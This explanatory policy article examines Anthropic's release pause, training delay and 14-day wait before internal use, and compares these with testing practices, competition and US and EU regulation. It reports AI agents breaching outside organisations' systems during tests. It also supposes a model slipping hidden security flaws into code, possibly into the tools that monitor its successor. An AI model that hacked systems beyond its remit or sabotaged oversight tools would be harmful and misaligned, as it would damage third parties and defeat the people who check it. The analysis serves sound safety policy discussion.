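| Measure | What Anthropic stops doing | What it may still do | When the measure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | Releasing new frontier models to the general public | Sell its existing models | When its classifiers catch misuse better |
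| Training delay | Starting to train its next model, originally due in November | Smaller research projects | In January at the earliest |
| 14-day wait | Using a newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable | Use it for alignment, security and other safety work | Two weeks after training |

The release pause protects outsiders from misuse of a finished model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches had slipped as a result. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause covers only some of the company's frontier models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it disclosed the pause, so it entered the pause with new products to sell. It can also lift the pause whenever it decides its classifiers are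 good enough.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for a new model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve alignment, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect the weights against theft. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. Protecting the weights before training makes sense because a company cannot recall weights once they are stolen or published.

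Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, and one reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the following weeks refining them anyway. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The disclosure makes it likely that Anthropic did postpone something, but not that the pause set it back a full six weeks.

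The 14-day wait concerns what happens inside Anthropic after it has trained a model, whether or not it ever releases it.

### Harm from models used only inside the company

An internally deployed model can harm people who have never used it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. These breaches did not depend on public release, so delaying it would not have prevented them.

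Internal use also affects later models. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its internal systems, according to a Fudan University summary of the company's own figures. Suppose a model writes 80,000 changes before the company notices that one in 10,000 contains a hidden security flaw. Switching the model off would leave about eight flaws in place, perhaps in the tools that train or monitor its successor, and staff would still have to find and repair them.

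The speed of AI development also depends on how much developers use AI in their own work. METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn, reviewing data and interviewing staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says about 80% of the speed-up was probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. It adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

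If a model helps build its successor, the successor may arrive before the company has mature data on the first. Amodei therefore wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, not only when it releases one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time, and report serious incidents.

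### What a 14-day wait can reveal

Anthropic's wait, like India's holding period for loans, gives some failures time to appear before the next step. Its value depends on how long failures take to appear. The table shows how many of the eventual failures would appear within Anthropic's 14 days and within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law, assuming that failures follow the same kind of curve as defaults in the loan example.

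| Average lag | After 14 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| 180 days | 7% | 28% | 39% |

A 14-day wait would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery, but even 90 days might have missed most of the harm to vulnerable users.

These percentages are too optimistic if a fault appears only when the model does capability research, because the model can't be used for that during the wait. Anthropic would have to rely on what Gans calls lab learning. According to Business Today, safety staff can start work on a model as soon as the company approves it for internal use. They could give it realistic research tasks and check whether it ignores limits or tampers with results. By the rule of three, 10,000 such tasks without a serious breach would still be consistent with as many as 300 breaches in the next million.

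The 14-day wait also slows research by less than 14 days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose about 2.3 days of progress in a 14-day wait and 10 to 15 days in a wait of 60 to 90 days. If it would double their speed, they lose seven days in a 14-day wait and 45 in a 90-day wait. The wait therefore matters more as AI does more of the research, which is also when an undetected fault could spread furthest.

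Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near a cliff, where the driver has to stop rather than slow down a little. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from much more dangerous AI. Even then, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Both totals overstate the delay if research continues with the older models.

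Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. His proposed law would apply the 60-to-90-day period to models much more capable than their predecessors and let a qualified agency extend it. That power to extend may matter more than the initial length, since a troubling result on day 13 is of little use if the research still starts on day 15. Under Anthropic's own rule, the company decides whether to wait longer and which projects count as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company has promised to check which projects use the new model during the two weeks.

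### Competition and testing time

Competition gives AI companies a reason to shorten their tests. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess new models, compared with months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can let testers run more tests in a day, but it helps less with finding abilities they haven't thought to test for.

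According to Amodei, the leading US developers are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only 12 to 23% of a six- to 12-month lead over China. A company that worries mainly about China can therefore test for much longer than one that worries about its American competitors, provided those competitors also wait.

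Waiting is also expensive. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, delaying it for six weeks would cost about $750 million in revenue. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a competitor and stayed there, the preemption risk described in an earlier section.

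Company policies can make one developer more likely to rush if another does. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

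Each policy has some logic, because a company that stops while everyone else continues may achieve little. But if every company can relax its rules after a competitor does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Amodei describes American leads as short, so the six-week delay suggests that Anthropic is sometimes willing to go further than its policy requires.

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Shareholders can now respond to such delays by selling, but on the day of the essay the share price rose 15.9% to $106.45. It had fallen below the listing price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

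The rise is weak evidence that investors approve of caution. They already knew about the training delay from the prospectus, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. Investors may also have taken the essay as a sign that Anthropic was confident enough in its lead to give up some of it.

Fear of China adds to the pressure to move quickly that competition at home already creates. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter regulation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China to protect the American lead and give US companies more time to be careful. The restrictions would allow more testing only if a law or agreement stopped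 the companies from using that time to race each other.

### Whether careful practice spreads

Amodei answers the pressure for speed with what he calls a race to the top. If a good safety practice helps a company attract better staff or more customers, its competitors have a reason to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

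The best recent example of one AI company following another's safety commitment is the use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI then did the same. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Competition seems to have spread the commitment faster than the access itself. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety.

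A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose very powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall chance is 70%. A delay that raised Anthropic's 80% to 85% would be worthwhile only if it lowered Anthropic's chance of being first by less than ten percentage points. A short delay could easily meet that condition, but stopping altogether would reduce the overall chance to 60%, because the rival would be first. The argument's weakness is that every developer can consider itself the careful one, and if they all do, they will all continue.

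An agreement that covered every developer would avoid this problem. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which said the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches observes that the statement gives no measurable limit, timetable or enforcement body. OpenAI has also suggested a technical measure of its base models' progress that companies could use to agree on a pace. A shared measure would make companies' promises easier to compare, but it would not stop a company from breaking its promise.

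Other critics doubt that Amodei's legal limits would be strong enough even if Congress adopted them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who thinks the proposals would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators do not know how to tell reliably whether a particular model will become dangerous, so a testing regime could give unsafe companies official approval.

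Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a law that implements it. He points to a draft bill the company promoted in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. The essay instead calls for federal rules that states could strengthen, and Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his priorities.

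### Who can compel a withdrawal

The US government showed in June that it could take a hosted model offline within hours. But export controls are a blunt tool for this, because they restrict who may use a model rather than what it does. The Fable 5 order led to a full withdrawal only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A company that could check might have kept serving Americans, and the controls would not have stopped its American staff from using the model internally.

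Amodei wants US regulators to have direct powers to block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk. An agency such as CAISI would decide which abilities require stronger safeguards, although he does not propose specific thresholds. Like Amodei's plan, a stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar has not become law. It would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules.

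Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that govern general-purpose models. Where necessary, it can require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It may first discuss the problem with the company and make any commitments the company offers legally binding.

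A company that ignores the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission can impose the fine before anyone has been hurt, whereas a claim under the Product Liability Directive requires that harm has already occurred.

The Commission can order a company to recall a model or stop offering it in the EU, but it cannot remove the model from the American market or retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also generally exempts a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes, as long as that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore withdraw a model from European customers and continue using it in California to build its next model.

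The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers what companies do internally, but it has no legal force. President Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. A company could keep using a model even if an auditor concluded that it should stop. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company going back on its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public.
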